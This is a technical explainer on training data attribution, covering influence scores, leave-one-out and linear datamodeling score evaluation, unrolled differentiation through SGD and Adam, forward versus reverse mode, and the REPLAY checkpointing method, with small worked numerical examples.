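# Training data attribution by differentiating through the training procedure: approaches, approximations and costs

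## What training data attribution asks, and how answers are checked

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behavior back to the examples in its training data. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by working through a large collection of examples, such as labeled photographs for an image classifier or stretches of text for a language model. The trained parameters contain no readable record of how each example changed them. An attribution method tries to reconstruct that record for one chosen output of the model by giving each training example a score. Engineers use the scores to find mislabeled data and decide what to train on next. The scores have also come up in disputes over copyright and payment for data.

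Most of the field starts from a counterfactual question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training point had been missing, and later work extends the question to groups of points. The question is about a particular output, called the query, because training sets contain millions or billions of examples and removing one hardly changes the model overall. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, one can still ask which examples mattered most for a given test input.

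The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for N examples takes N further training runs, which is slow even for small models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that one of its attributions for a small image classifier takes 15 minutes on a single GPU, or three to five times as long as training the model. One training run therefore takes three to five minutes, and leaving out each of the 50,000 training images in turn would occupy that GPU for three to six months. Retraining for every group of examples is impractical because N examples form 2^N possible subsets. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an example's contribution over all of these subsets, would need a run for each, according to *Bergson* (2026), the paper behind an open-source attribution library.

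Some methods retrain the model on random subsets of the training data and fit scores to the results. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that this predicts well but requires training thousands of models. Other methods search for training examples whose text or internal representation resembles the query. This takes little compute, but when Park and colleagues tested representation similarity, it did not meaningfully predict how outputs change when the training data change. The remaining methods compute scores from derivatives, and understanding them requires a little calculus and some idea of how training works.

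### Loss, gradient descent and curvature

The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next in the text. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training set.

It does so by following slopes. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, lists one slope per parameter: how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and steps again. Going through the whole dataset for every step would be wasteful, so each step uses a mini-batch, a small random selection of B examples:

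θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ), summed over the examples i in the batch.

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. A full run has T steps, each starting where the previous one ended. One pass through the dataset is an epoch.

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. With one parameter, it is the second derivative, so the loss θ² has slope 2θ and Hessian 2. With many parameters, it is a square table of second derivatives, where each entry is the rate at which one slope changes as one parameter changes. GPT-2 small, an old language model that recurs in these experiments because it takes little compute to train, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 million billion entries, too many to write out in practice. The Hessian still matters for attribution because removing an example slightly shifts the parameters at which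 every later gradient is computed, and the Hessian determines how much those gradients change.

The last concept needed is the first-order Taylor approximation, which uses a function's value and slope at one point to predict its value at a nearby point: g(x + h) ≈ g(x) + g′(x)·h. For g(x) = x² at x = 3, a step of h = 0.1 gives a prediction of 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61. A step of 1 gives 15, but the true value is 16. The error comes from the function's curvature and grows roughly with the square of the step size.

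### From a yes-or-no choice to a weight

An example is either in the training set or out of it, and one cannot differentiate with respect to a binary choice. Multiplying each example's loss by a number, its data weight wᵢ, makes the choice continuous. A weight of 1 is normal training, a weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 0.9 scales its loss gradient to nine tenths of the usual size. Intermediate weights matter only because they connect the real dataset continuously to the counterfactual one, which makes it possible to differentiate the result of training with respect to wᵢ.

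Ilyas and Engstrom write the whole pipeline as a function of these weights. The vector w holds all N of them. The learning algorithm A turns w into trained parameters A(w), with everything besides the data (model design, learning rates and so on) folded into A. A measurement φ turns the parameters into one number, usually the loss on a test example. The composed function

f(w) = φ(A(w))

goes straight from a weighting of the data to the model output. Evaluating it at a new w normally means training a model. The influence score of example i is the slope of f in the direction of wᵢ at the point where all weights equal 1, and the Taylor approximation then predicts the output for any other dataset:

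f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) · scoreᵢ.

Removing one example changes its weight by −1, so the predicted effect on the output is minus its score. For a group, the predicted effect is minus the sum of the examples' scores.

Suppose, for example, that the model is a single number θ fitted to 100 measurements by weighted least squares, so that A(w) is their weighted average. The measurements average 3, and one of them is 13. The query is the squared error on a test value of 4, which is (3 − 4)² = 1. Raising the weight of the 13 increases the average at a rate of (13 − 3)/100 = 0.1, and the squared error falls at twice that rate, so the score is −0.2 and the predicted effect of removal is +0.2. Deleting the measurement and refitting gives an average of 2.899 and a squared error of 1.212, an increase of 0.212. The prediction is therefore about 6% too low, but it required no refitting.

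Differentiating f is harder for a neural network than for an average, because an average has an explicit formula, while a trained network is defined only by its sequence of update steps.

### Leaving out one example

The most literal check on a score is to carry out the removal. Leave-one-out retraining trains with and without example i and subtracts:

leave-one-out effect = query loss without i − query loss with i.

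A positive difference means that the example was helping, and the matching influence score is negative.

Measuring an example's effect by retraining is also noisy, because two runs on identical data differ if their random starting points or data orders differ, often by more than one example's effect. Evaluators therefore average over many random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a method based on compressed gradients, used 50 seeds in a check on 1,024 text sequences, 50 of them chosen at random for removal. Each seed required training one GPT-2 small model on all the sequences and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs to measure the effects of 50 examples. Within a seed, all runs shared their starting parameters and their batches. Removing a sequence reduced its batch from eight to seven and did not shift the later ones. The better of the two methods tested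 reached an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

Leave-one-out retraining removes an example from the entire run. A narrower definition measures the effect of skipping the example at only one step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) call this the trajectory-specific leave-one-out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, and credit the idea to 2019 work by Hara and colleagues. To compute it for an example in the batch at step s, one replays the whole run with the same starting parameters and batches, but omits that example's gradient at step s. The value is again the query loss without the example minus the query loss with it. The two runs are identical up to step s, where their parameters start to differ by a small multiple of one gradient. Every later step can enlarge that difference, shrink it or change its direction.

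Under this definition, two identical examples can have different effects because they appear at different times. A score computed from the final model alone cannot reflect this difference. The definition suits large language models, which are often trained on each text only once, in a definite order. Evaluating it by brute force takes just as much computation, because every value requires rerunning all the steps after s, and a run with T steps and batches of B examples has T × B values. Wang and colleagues computed true values only for a small network that reads handwritten digits. They dropped examples from the last epoch in one setting and from every epoch in the other, where they predicted the effect by summing the single-step estimates.

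### The linear datamodeling score

Removing more records at once gives a stronger signal. In online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from data that its own actions generate, the effect of a single record is so faint that *RL-IF* (2026) also tests its scores by removing 4,096 records at a time. For supervised learning, Park and colleagues had already made group removal a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

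1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size (half the data, say).
2. Train a model on each subset, usually several times with different seeds, and average the query loss over the seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured loss, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
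5. Do the same for many queries, with the same retrained models, and average.

Suppose six training examples have influence scores a = −0.30, b = −0.20, c = −0.05, d = 0, e = +0.05 and f = +0.10 on the loss of some query. Five subsets keep three examples each (the losses are invented):

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | −0.55 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
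| a, d, e | −0.25 | 2 | 1.30 | 3 |
| b, c, f | −0.15 | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| b, e, f | −0.05 | 4 | 1.45 | 4 |
| d, e, f | +0.15 | 5 | 1.70 | 5 |

The rankings differ by one place in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula, 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (M(M² − 1)), gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Five subsets are far too few for a reliable estimate, though. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the usual estimate is biased when M is small, and applies a classical correction that also uses the share of subset pairs in the right order. For the table above, the correction changes 0.9 to 1.0, which mostly shows how imprecise the first figure was. In the paper's image-classification experiment, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Randomness between training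 runs also pulls the score toward zero, and correcting for that reproduced the usual five-seed result with between a half and a fifth as many runs.

Savings of this kind matter because the test requires training so many models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets and 5 to 100 runs for each, depending on the task, or 500 to 10,000 trained models. Researchers comparing methods on small models can train that many, but someone who only wants to tune a method's settings cannot, as *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) observes.

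Published LDS values also depend on how much data the test removes, so an LDS of 0.4 with half the data removed is not equivalent to an LDS of 0.4 with 1% removed. The *LoRIF* experiments train on half the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove between 1% and 20%, and their predictions get worse toward the upper end, as expected of a Taylor approximation further from its starting point. Removing only one example turns the LDS into a leave-one-out test, and Bae and colleagues saw scores drop sharply in that case, probably because the measured effects were too noisy.

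### What the score leaves out

The LDS compares only ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted losses are the right size. Multiplying every score in the example by a thousand would make the predicted losses absurd but leave the LDS at 0.9. Such errors of scale occur in practice. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against actual losses, the predictions of two established methods had the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph. Anyone who needs to know how much a loss will change, and not just which dataset would be worse, needs to compare the predicted and actual values directly.

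The LDS also assumes that effects add up. If a training set contains two copies of the only page that states some fact, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, but deleting both removes the fact. No pair of individual scores can be added to match both results. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the LDS as a test of how useful additive scores are for prediction, and evaluates models that capture interactions on their direct predictions instead.

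Tests also differ in which examples they remove. A random subset mixes examples that help a query with examples that hurt it, but people usually act on the highest-scored examples, so some tests remove those instead. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that a single very inaccurate score can spoil the sums used to compute the LDS, so a method may do badly on the LDS and still rank mostly the right examples first.

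Targeted removal tests check attributions directly by deleting training examples based on their rank and retraining. Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that their models classified correctly, deleted the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful for each one, and checked whether the classification flipped after retraining. This took up to 1,800 training runs per method. *LoRIF* reports a similar test for text, with 232,585 training sequences. Deleting the top-ranked 1% for a query raised the model's perplexity on that query (the exponential of the average loss per token) by about 2.9, and deleting the bottom-ranked 1% lowered it by about 0.7. The test covered only ten queries, and deleting data also shortened training, so part of each change doesn't depend on which sequences were deleted.

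For models too large to retrain even once, *LoRIF* uses a "tail patch" test instead, which takes one extra training step on the top-ranked examples, starting from the finished model, and measures how much more probable the query text becomes. On GPT-2 small, the test's results tracked the LDS closely for gradient-based methods. However, the test measures the effect of seeing an example again at the end of training, which can differ considerably from the effect of never having seen it.

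## The derivative of a trained model with respect to its data

To find how a trained model depends on one data weight, one can follow a small change in that weight through the run, one update at a time. With the weights written in, the update of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the mini-batch form of gradient descent) is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/B) · Σ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ), summed over the examples i in the batch.

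The starting parameters, the batches and their order are fixed, so the final parameters θ_T depend only on the weights. The divisor B also stays fixed when a weight falls to 0, because dividing by a smaller number would enlarge the contributions of the other examples in the batch. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019), which brought this derivative into data attribution, follows the same convention.

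### Following one weight through the run

Let dₜ be the derivative of the parameters θₜ with respect to wⱼ, the weight of example j. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it starts at zero because the initial parameters do not depend on the example weights.

If example j is in the batch at step t, a small increase in its weight makes its gradient contribute slightly more to the update. The direct effect at that step is to change the parameters by −(ηₜ/B) · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ) per unit of added weight.

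Once the parameters differ from those of the original run, every later step can change that difference, even without example j in the batch. A difference of dₜ changes the average gradient by Hₜdₜ, where Hₜ is the average Hessian of the examples in the batch. The update subtracts ηₜ times that change, so a difference of dₜ before the step becomes (I − ηₜHₜ)dₜ after it. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Adding the direct effect gives

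dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) dₜ − (ηₜ/B) · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ),

where the last term appears only if example j is in the batch.

The matrix Jₜ = I − ηₜHₜ is the Jacobian of the update. It maps a small difference in the parameters before a step to the difference after it. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, it multiplies the difference by 1 − ηₜh. A difference in a flat direction therefore persists to the end of training, while one in a moderately curved direction shrinks at every step. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the factor is greater than 1 and the difference grows.

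Applying the recursion from the start of training to the end gives the unrolled derivative:

d_T = − Σ (ηₛ/B) · J_last ⋯ Jₛ₊₂ Jₛ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₛ), summed over the steps s at which example j was in the batch.

Each term is the direct effect at one step, multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps to propagate it to the end of the run. The influence score on a query φ is the inner product of d_T with the query's gradient, ∇φ(θ_T) · d_T.

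Ordinary training needs only first derivatives of the loss. Differentiating through training means differentiating the update, which already contains a gradient, so the result involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This is why a metagradient is a higher-order derivative. The formula needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector v, not the whole Hessian. To get this product, one takes the inner product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiates it with v held constant. With one parameter and the loss θ³, for example, the gradient times v is 3θ²v, and its derivative is 6θv, the second derivative times v. Software that computes gradients automatically can do this in a few lines of code, using about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

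The derivation does not require training to have reached an optimum. The derivative depends on the learning-rate schedule, when training stopped and where each example appeared in the run. It is also specific to one run. Bae and colleagues consider the effect on a single run too noisy and idiosyncratic, so they aim to estimate its average over many random batch orders. Computing that average with exact unrolling would require a separate derivative for each run.

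### A run of three steps

Suppose we train a model with a single parameter θ on three data points: 0, 0 and 3. The loss on a point x is half the squared distance, ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x and its Hessian is 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes three steps on the full dataset with a learning rate of 0.5, always dividing the summed gradient by 3. The average of the data is 1, and each step halves θ's distance to it, so θ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

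The Jacobian of every step is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which means that each step also halves any difference that earlier steps have caused. For the point at 3, the derivative adds up as follows:

| Step | θ before the step | Gradient of the point at 3 | Direct effect | Later halvings | Effect on the final θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.417 | 1 | 0.208 |
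| 3 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Total | | | | | 0.708 |

The last step accounts for more than half of the total, although its direct effect is the smallest, because no later step shrinks it.

Retraining with a weight of 0.9 on the point at 3 changes the final θ by −0.0724. The derivative predicts −0.1 × 0.708 = −0.0708, which is about 2% too small. Removing the point leaves only the two zeros, so θ never moves from 0 and the change is −0.875. The prediction is −0.708, which is 19% too small. Making the change in weight ten times as large made the absolute error about a hundred times as large, as expected of a first-order Taylor approximation.

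The derivative is exact in both cases. The prediction for removal is inaccurate because removing the point also removes its curvature from every later step. The average Hessian falls from 1 to 2/3, so the factor by which each step multiplies earlier differences rises from 1/2 to 1 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3. Early effects therefore fade less than the derivative predicts. With the correct factor, the three effects are 0.222, 0.278 and 0.375, which add up to 0.875.

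Skipping the point at only one step does not change the later Jacobians, so the predictions for those single omissions (−0.125, −0.208 and −0.375) are exact. Their sum, however, does not equal the effect of leaving the point out of all three steps. In a neural network, the effect of even a single omission is harder to predict because the Hessian changes as the parameters move.

An influence score may therefore fail to match the result of retraining for two reasons. The score may approximate the derivative poorly, or removing the data may be too large a change for any derivative to predict well. More careful computation can correct a poor approximation, but it would not have improved the prediction of −0.708, which came from an exact derivative.

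### Forward and reverse mode

The unrolled formula for a score is a long product of matrices, with the gradient of a training example at one end and the gradient of the query at the other. Multiplying it out from either end gives the same result, but the two directions require very different amounts of computational resources.

Forward mode starts from the training example and computes dₜ alongside training, using the recursion above. It needs no record of past steps and gives the derivative at every step of the run. But every training example needs its own dₜ, which is as large as the model. For GPT-2 small and only 1,000 training sequences, this means storing 124 billion numbers, or about 500 gigabytes at four bytes each. Each step also takes one Hessian-vector product per example, so the method requires at least as much computation as retraining without each example in turn. The final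 vectors can then be reused for any number of queries, with one inner product per score.

Reverse mode starts from the query. It sets u = ∇φ(θ_T) and then goes through the training steps from last to first. At each step t it does two things:

1. For every example i in the batch, add −(ηₜ/B) · u · ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ) to the example's score.
2. Replace u by u − ηₜHₜu.

After the second operation, u holds the derivative of the query with respect to the parameters before step t. There is only one such vector, no matter how many training examples there are, and a single pass produces all their scores. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, applies the same idea to the network's layers instead of the training steps.

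In the three-step example, let the query be the loss on a test value of 2, which is ½(θ − 2)². At θ = 0.875 its gradient is −1.125, and the backward pass runs as follows:

| Step | u | Direct effect of the 3 | Added to the score of the 3 | Direct effect of each 0 | Added to the score of each 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.125 | 0.375 | −0.422 | −0.125 | 0.141 |
| 2 | −0.563 | 0.417 | −0.234 | −0.083 | 0.047 |
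| 1 | −0.281 | 0.500 | −0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.797 | | 0.188 |

More weight on the 3 would lower the test loss, and more weight on either 0 would raise it. The score of the 3 is −1.125 × 0.708, and forward mode would give the same value. Removing the 3 raises the test loss by 1.367, compared with a predicted 0.797. This prediction is less accurate than the one for the parameter because the query has curvature of its own.

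*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares the computing time and memory that the two modes need. Forward mode's computing time grows with the number of inputs, such as data weights, while reverse mode's hardly depends on it. Attribution usually concerns one query and thousands or millions of examples, which favors reverse mode. Forward mode suits cases with few inputs and many outputs, such as finding how one weight shared by a whole data source affects hundreds of test outputs. The drawback of reverse mode is memory, because it needs the parameters from every training step in reverse order and ordinary training overwrites them.

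### Momentum and Adam

Many optimizers carry more than the parameters from one step to the next. Momentum, for instance, replaces the current gradient gₜ by a running average mₜ:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ mₜ.

When the optimizer keeps a running average of gradients with β = 0.9, it applies 10% of a batch's gradient immediately, 9% at the next step, 8.1% at the one after, and so on. An example's gradient therefore keeps changing the parameters after its batch has passed. Two runs with identical parameters but different running averages will have different parameters after the next step, so a derivative that tracks only the parameters misses part of the example's effect.

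The remedy is to differentiate the whole optimizer state. Let sₜ contain the parameters and everything else that the optimizer carries into step t. Franceschi and colleagues treat any optimizer as a rule that turns one state into the next. If Dₜ is the derivative of the state with respect to a data weight, the recursion becomes

Dₜ₊₁ = Aₜ Dₜ + bₜ,

where Aₜ is the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one, and bₜ is the direct effect of the data weight on the new state. For plain SGD, Aₜ is I − ηₜHₜ and bₜ is the direct effect derived above. The computation in Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* also works on the full optimizer state, in reverse mode.

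Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares. In the usual form of the update, with all operations applied separately to each parameter,

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε).

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and Adam corrects them. If t starts at 0, the corrected averages are m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹). The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

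The state now consists of θ, m and v, three numbers for every parameter, so the Jacobian of each step has nine blocks. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives all nine for AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and builds an approximate attribution method on them. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero and removing the division and the shrinkage gives I − ηₜHₜ again. In reverse mode, the vector u also has three parts, and those for m and v start at zero because the query depends only on the final parameters.

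Under Adam, an example affects both the numerator and the denominator of the update. A large gradient raises v, the running average of squared gradients in the denominator, which makes later steps smaller for the same parameters. With a typical β₂ of 0.999, about 37% of an example's contribution to v remains after 1,000 steps.

An example's effects on the numerator and denominator of Adam's update can cancel. At the first step, the corrected averages equal the gradient and its square, so Adam moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. Giving one example slightly more weight leaves that move unchanged, unless a gradient is close to zero. A formula that accounted only for the numerator would wrongly give a sizable effect on this step. The example still changes m and v, which affect later steps.

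### From tuning hyperparameters to attribution

Researchers first differentiated through training to tune hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, normally chosen before a run. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) credit Bengio with proposing the idea in 2000 and Domke with applying it to small problems in 2012. They computed exact gradients by working backward through entire runs of SGD with momentum. In one experiment, they jointly optimized 800 learning rates for a small network that reads handwritten digits, with separate rates for the weights and biases of each of four layers at each of 100 steps.

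Maclaurin and colleagues also treated the training data as a hyperparameter. They began with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on these images would do well on 10,000 real ones. They noted that the same procedure yields gradients with respect to the weighting of the data.

Franceschi and colleagues corrupted the labels of half of 5,000 training digits, then gave each digit its own weight between 0 and 1. They used reverse-mode differentiation to adjust these weights to lower the loss on 5,000 correctly labeled validation digits, and capped the total weight so that the weights of harmful examples would drop to zero. The method identified corrupted examples. The gradient used to adjust the weights is a vector of influence scores for the validation loss, although the method was designed to learn better weights, not to explain a finished model.

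Hara and colleagues turned the derivative into an attribution method. Earlier influence formulas assumed that training had found the optimum, but in practice people often stop training when validation error is lowest. Hara and colleagues therefore defined an example's SGD-influence as the difference between the final parameters of two runs, an ordinary one and one that skips the example every time it comes up. Their estimate of this difference is the unrolled derivative with its sign reversed. Their algorithm records the parameters, learning rate and batch at every training step, then computes the scores in a reverse pass.

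"Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD" tested its estimates by retraining small models without each of 200 training examples in turn, and repeated the experiment on 100 random samples from each of three datasets (tabular records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits). It compared the estimated and actual effects of removing each example using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical. For logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, SGD-influence averaged 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a neural network with two layers of eight units, SGD-influence averaged 0.75 on the tabular records, 0.45 on the newsgroup posts and 0.45 on the digits, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions. SGD-influence was more accurate in every case, but it was much less accurate for the neural networks than for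 logistic regression, probably because the networks' curvature changes more during training.

The accompanying theory gives only weak guarantees. For strongly convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, but it is so loose that estimating zero for every example would also satisfy it. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when longer runs use smaller learning rates.

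Hara and colleagues then used the scores to clean the training data of image classifiers, with 50,000 images of digits (MNIST) and 40,000 photographs (CIFAR-10). The full method retraced all 20 epochs of training. A second version retraced only the last epoch, so it needed less computation and had to record only that epoch. With both versions, test error fell significantly when the researchers removed the 10 to 1,000 digits or the 10 to 100 photographs with the most harmful scores. Since the two versions did about equally well, the researchers concluded that retracing one epoch is enough in practice.

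That conclusion holds for a narrower task than attribution in general. In the main experiment, retraining used the removed images for 19 epochs and left them out only in the last one, so the lower-compute version, which starts at the last epoch, covered the whole period in which the data differed. Every image also appeared in every epoch, so the harmful ones could be identified from the last epoch alone. A method that starts at the last epoch gives no score to an example used only once, early in training. Bae and colleagues raise the same objection for models trained in several stages on different data.

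For years, exact unrolling was used only on small models. As of 2024, the largest such model Bae and colleagues knew of was one of Hara and colleagues' networks, with 300,000 parameters. A year later, Ilyas and Engstrom applied the exact derivative to GPT-2 small, which is about 400 times that size.

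## Computing the derivative exactly without storing every step

Reverse mode processes the training steps from last to first, so a program must either store the optimizer states that training normally overwrites or recover them.

### Saving the whole run

The most direct method is to apply automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in deep learning, to the entire training run. This software runs a program forward, stores the intermediate results of every elementary operation, and then applies the chain rule backward through them. The stored results of a single training step fit on a GPU, but for a whole run their volume grows with the total number of operations in training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed at terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits.

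Step-wise differentiation saves only the optimizer state at each step. On the way back, the program loads one state, reruns that single step with automatic differentiation switched on, and throws the intermediate results away before moving to the step before. Write sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w) for the update at step t, where s is the optimizer state and w the vector of data weights. As before, u holds the derivative of the query with respect to the state. For each t from T − 1 down to 0, the program then does the following:

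1. Load the state sₜ and the batch for step t.
2. Rerun the step and compute the single number q = uₜ₊₁ · hₜ(sₜ, w), treating uₜ₊₁ as a constant.
3. Add the derivative of q with respect to w to the influence scores.
4. Set uₜ to the derivative of q with respect to sₜ.

These steps reproduce the formulas for gradient descent, as a model with one parameter illustrates. With the loss ½(θ − x)² and one example per batch, q = u · (θ − ηw(θ − x)). Its derivative with respect to w is −ηu(θ − x), which is u times the direct effect. Its derivative with respect to θ, at w = 1, is u(1 − η), which is u times the Jacobian. The same four steps work for any differentiable optimizer, which avoids deriving the nine blocks of Adam's Jacobian by hand.

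The remaining problem is storage. For Hara and colleagues' largest network, each saved step took only 1.2 megabytes, so 10,000 steps would take 12 gigabytes. A model with a billion parameters trained with Adam has three billion numbers in its optimizer state, or 12 gigabytes per step in 32-bit precision. Saving 10,000 steps would take 120 terabytes.

### Running training in reverse

Maclaurin and colleagues tried to avoid saving states by recovering them from the finished model. With momentum, the optimizer carries the running average mₜ that produced the last move, so one can undo a step in this order:

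θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + ηₜ mₜ

gₜ = the batch gradient at θₜ

mₜ₋₁ = (mₜ − (1 − β) gₜ) / β.

Plain gradient descent does not allow this, because undoing its last step requires the gradient at θₜ, which is the point we are trying to find.

With exact arithmetic, the procedure would retrace the whole run. On a real computer it fails because each forward step multiplies the running average by β and rounds the result, and each backward step divides by β, which enlarges the rounding errors. With β = 0.9, this division alone magnifies an error about 1.11 times per step, or about 38,000 times over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues found that the reversed run ended far from the real starting point and usually overflowed.

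Higher numerical precision would only postpone the failure. Training should bring many different starting points to similar low-loss solutions, so it necessarily discards information about where it began, and a program that reverses training has to get that information from a source other than the final state.

Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored exactly the digits that each step loses. They represented parameters and running averages as integers and β as a fraction, such as 9/10. Integer division leaves remainders, which their program packed into a compact buffer and later used to restore the original values. Each step loses log₂(1/β) bits per parameter, or about 0.15 bits for β = 0.9. Storing these bits takes about 200 times less memory than saving a new 32-bit number at each step, and about 1,000 times less for β = 0.98.

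For a billion parameters, 10,000 steps and β = 0.9, the buffer would grow to about 190 gigabytes, which is feasible. The method also needs no extra training runs. However, it requires a reversible optimizer and fixed-point arithmetic. Engstrom and colleagues note that current large-scale training does not support fixed-point arithmetic. Maclaurin and colleagues expected the method to extend to Adam, but demonstrated it only for SGD with momentum.

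They also considered saving the parameters at only some steps and recomputing the rest, but rejected this because it would need too much memory for large networks trained on thousands of batches. Ten years later, a recursive version of that idea made exact derivatives possible for much larger models.

### REPLAY

If training is deterministic, a program can recover any optimizer state by rerunning the steps from an earlier saved one. Saving every second state, for example, halves the storage and adds T/2 steps of computation. Computer scientists call this technique rematerialization and have used it since at least the early 1980s. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm applies this technique recursively. It splits the run into k segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and then splits each segment again when the backward pass reaches it.

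Consider a run of 27 steps with k = 3. The backward pass needs states 26, 25, 24 and so on down to 0.

1. The original run goes through all 27 steps and saves states 0, 9 and 18.
2. Starting from state 18, the program repeats six steps and saves states 21 and 24.
3. Starting from state 24, it repeats two steps and saves states 25 and 26.
4. It now has three consecutive states, so it performs the backward step on 26, 25 and 24 and deletes them.
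5. It goes back to state 21, recovers 22 and 23, and continues in the same way until it has finished state 18. Then it treats the segments that start at states 9 and 0 like the first one.

The program holds at most seven states at a time (0, 9, 18, 21, 24, 25 and 26) instead of 27. It performs 27 steps in the original run, 18 to split the three long segments and 18 to split the nine short ones, for a total of 63, or 2.3 times as many as training alone.

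In general, the splitting goes log_k(T) levels deep, with up to k saved states per level, so Engstrom and colleagues give the storage as on the order of k log_k(T) states and the computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. For the 27-step run, these formulas give nine states and four training runs. The actual counts are lower because neighboring levels share a state and each repetition stops before the end of its segment.

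For the billion-parameter model and 10,000 steps, the formulas give:

| Method | States stored | Storage | Forward steps, in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 120 TB | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 100 | 200 | 2.4 TB | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | 40 | 480 GB | 5 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | about 27 | about 320 GB | about 14 |

With k = 10, the states fit on a single ordinary disk. Reducing k to 2 saves only another third of the storage but nearly triples the forward computation, so very small values of k are rarely worthwhile.

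### From operation counts to running time

The table counts only forward steps of training, but the backward pass also has to differentiate the gradient computed in each step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that differentiating that gradient takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. An ordinary backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the work in a training step, so differentiating every step adds the equivalent of roughly 1.3 to 2 training runs.

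If the repeated steps are counted individually, as in the 27-step example, REPLAY with k = 10 and T = 10,000 needs forward steps equivalent to 3.7 training runs, below the formula's limit of 5. The backward pass brings the total to between 5 and 6 runs. With k = 100, the forward steps take 2 runs and the total is between 3.3 and 4. Ilyas and Engstrom report three to five times the training time, which is about what one would expect with enough disk space to split the run only once or twice. Each further query needs its own backward pass.

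Operation counts understate the computing time, because ordinary training uses optimizations that do not yet work for second derivatives. The 2025 implementation of REPLAY required 32-bit numbers or the slightly less precise TensorFloat-32 format, while large models usually train with faster 16-bit formats. It also could not use FlashAttention, a widely used program that speeds up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Engstrom and colleagues knew of no equivalent for a backward pass over a backward pass. For a team that trains with these optimizations, computing the derivative should therefore take more than five times as much computing time as its usual training run.

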